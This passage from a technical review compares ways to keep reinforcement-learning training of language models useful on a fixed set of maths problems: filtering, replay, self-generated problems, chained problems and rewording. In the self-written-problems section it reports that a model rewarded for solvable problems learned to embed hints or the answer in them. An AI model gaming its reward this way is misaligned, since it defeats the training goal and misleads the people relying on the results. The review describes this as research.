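Filtering also increases repetition. When every batch comes from the same 2,400 problems, the model trains on each one about five times as often per update as it would without filtering. These are the problems the model finds hard, where lucky answers are most likely. Filtering strengthens a weak training signal, and the AIME gain that *DAPO* reports may well be real, but there is little reason to expect filtering to prevent overfitting. The 45-pass run used the DAPO algorithm, and its held-out accuracy still declined.

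Baroian and Berger point out that permanently removing solved problems also risks forgetting, since nothing then penalizes the model for getting worse at them. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) presents ReMind, which returns to mastered problems as training continues. It uses the share of correct rollouts to detect partial forgetting, such as a drop from eight correct answers out of eight to six. The model will not have forgotten most of the problems it revisits, so part of the compute used on them produces no learning.

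Chen and colleagues argue for a much stricter idea of which problems are finished. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the benefit to pass@k of a small increase in p is proportional to

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

With k at 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to a problem's success rate is 256 for a problem the model never solves, about 20 at a success rate of 1%, and practically zero at one success in eight. By this standard, a problem with one correct rollout in 8 needs no more training. Bayesian Boundary Gating directs updates to the problems with the most left to gain, and it improved average pass@k over a wide range of k. It was designed to prevent the loss of pass@k, which is a different problem from a stall in average accuracy.

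### Replaying informative problems

Baroian and Berger's Prompt Replay (March 2026) brings useful problems back sooner. After each training step, it stores the problems that the model solved in 25 to 75% of its attempts. These problems can fill up to three quarters of a later batch, starting with those closest to 50%. A problem must wait 10 steps before it returns, and it can return at most 15 times. The model writes new responses each time.

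Problems that the model solves 50% of the time are favoured because the size of the training signal depends on the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model solves the problem. This variance is 0.25 when the model solves a problem half the time and 0.09 when it solves it 90% of the time.

Replay wasted fewer rollouts, but its early lead over ordinary training didn't last. Each comparison was between single runs, and Baroian and Berger cite an estimate that results can vary by up to 2 points between runs, so replay's small deficit at the end could be chance. The early lead is mostly a saving in time, and it was largest when the problems were hard for the model and generating responses was the slowest part of training.

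The method also reduces variety. Because 24 of the 32 problems in a batch come from the store, only 8 are new, and the model works through the full collection at a quarter of the usual speed.

### Writing new problems

Liang and colleagues have the model write its own new problems during training. The method has four steps:

1. The model attempts the original problems, and the program picks out those it seldom solves.
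2. The model reads one of its correct solutions to such a problem and writes a new problem that should have the same answer.
3. The model attempts the new problem, and the program compares its responses with the original answer.
4. The program updates the model on all three tasks: solving the originals, writing new problems and solving those.

The new problem keeps the original answer, so nobody has to work out a new one. At first, the researchers rewarded the model for writing any new problem it could solve, but the model learned to put hints, or even the answer itself, into the problem. The researchers then rewarded it only for problems it solved sometimes but not too often.

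The researchers also extended ordinary training until the model had seen as many problem–solution pairs as in their method. In another run, they kept the original problems and sampled extra rollouts for the hard ones. The table gives separate averages for the two AIME exams and for four other mathematics tests, because the researchers used the AIME scores to choose the checkpoints.

| Training | AIME accuracy | Other tests, accuracy | AIME pass@32 | Other tests, pass@32 |
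|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.4 | 19.1 | 47.5 | 43.1 |
| Ordinary, extended | 31.5 | 21.2 | 52.5 | 43.2 |
| Extra rollouts on hard problems | 27.8 | 18.7 | 59.4 | 46.7 |
| Self-written problems | 39.9 | 22.0 | 68.0 | 45.6 |

Training on self-written problems beat extended training by more than 8 points of accuracy on AIME, but by only 0.8 points on the other four tests, which is too small to mean much. Pass@32 on those four tests was 2.4 points higher than with extended training, but extra rollouts on the original hard problems did at least as well. Some of the AIME advantage may come from choosing checkpoints by AIME score, and some from the test's whole-number answers. Extended training also raised accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show whether new problems can reverse a decline that has already begun.

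Xu and colleagues combine existing problems before training starts. In their example, the answer to the first problem, the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, is 7. The combined problem defines X as this sum, replaces the number 1 in a second problem with Y, and defines Y as X − 6. Its final answer is the answer to the second problem, but the model has to solve both to reach it.

Training on 12,000 joined problems instead of the 12,000 originals raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average over six exams from 28.1% to 30.3%. Training on 199,000 joined problems raised it to 31.4%. Two thirds of the gain therefore came without a larger prompt set, perhaps because joined problems are harder and take longer to saturate. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models gained a similar 2.4 to 4.3 points. The 30-billion-parameter model gained more than 10 points, but its ordinary run scored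 well below the 14-billion-parameter model's, so that run probably went wrong.

The researchers also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the original problems, then on pairs, and then on chains of three. Its average rose to 34.4% after the pairs and 36.4% after the chains. This suggests that changing the problems helps once the model has solved most of them, but part of the gain may come from longer training.

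Rewording alone seems less useful. In the same comparison, 12,000 problems from MetaMath, a collection of reworded problems, gave an average of 22.8%, lower than the originals. Liang and colleagues got a better result by adding 36,000 MetaMath problems to the originals and replacing them with similar ones at step 300. Entropy fell more slowly, then rose after the replacement, and pass@32 improved around the same time. Reworded problems may therefore be worth adding to a prompt set but not substituting for it. They also keep the same answers, so a model that recognized a problem could still benefit from having memorized its answer.

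More recent methods renew the prompt set automatically. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) repeatedly turns hard problems into new ones matched to the model's current ability. *Not All Prompts Are Equal* (2026) applies a similar cycle to problems with images. It scores each problem by how useful its rollouts are, has a teacher model rewrite the low-scoring ones, and returns the new versions to training. The teacher requires extra compute and may also supply knowledge that the original problems didn't contain. *TTVS* (2026) has the model paraphrase unlabelled test questions and treats the model's most common answer as correct, so if that answer is wrong, the error would spread to every paraphrase. Since the model trains on the test questions, its score on them is no longer a held-out result.

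### Training without repetition

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that never trains on the same prompt twice. Later in training, Cursor sampled harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by signs such as the number of turns and the amount of reasoning in the model's attempts. On held-out tasks, both average performance and the best result from several attempts improved throughout training. In many runs that repeat problems, pass@k falls instead, but Cursor reports no comparison run with repeated tasks, so the improvement may have other causes.

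Cursor also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. Its reward covers length and style as well as correctness, so equally correct responses can receive slightly different rewards, and the division would turn these tiny differences into full-sized advantages. The same problem could affect any run with extra reward terms, because the model would keep receiving strong updates from problems it had already solved.

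Cursor's practice may not be typical, because it has a large supply of coding tasks. A developer with a few thousand mathematics problems could do the same only by keeping the run very short or by generating new problems.
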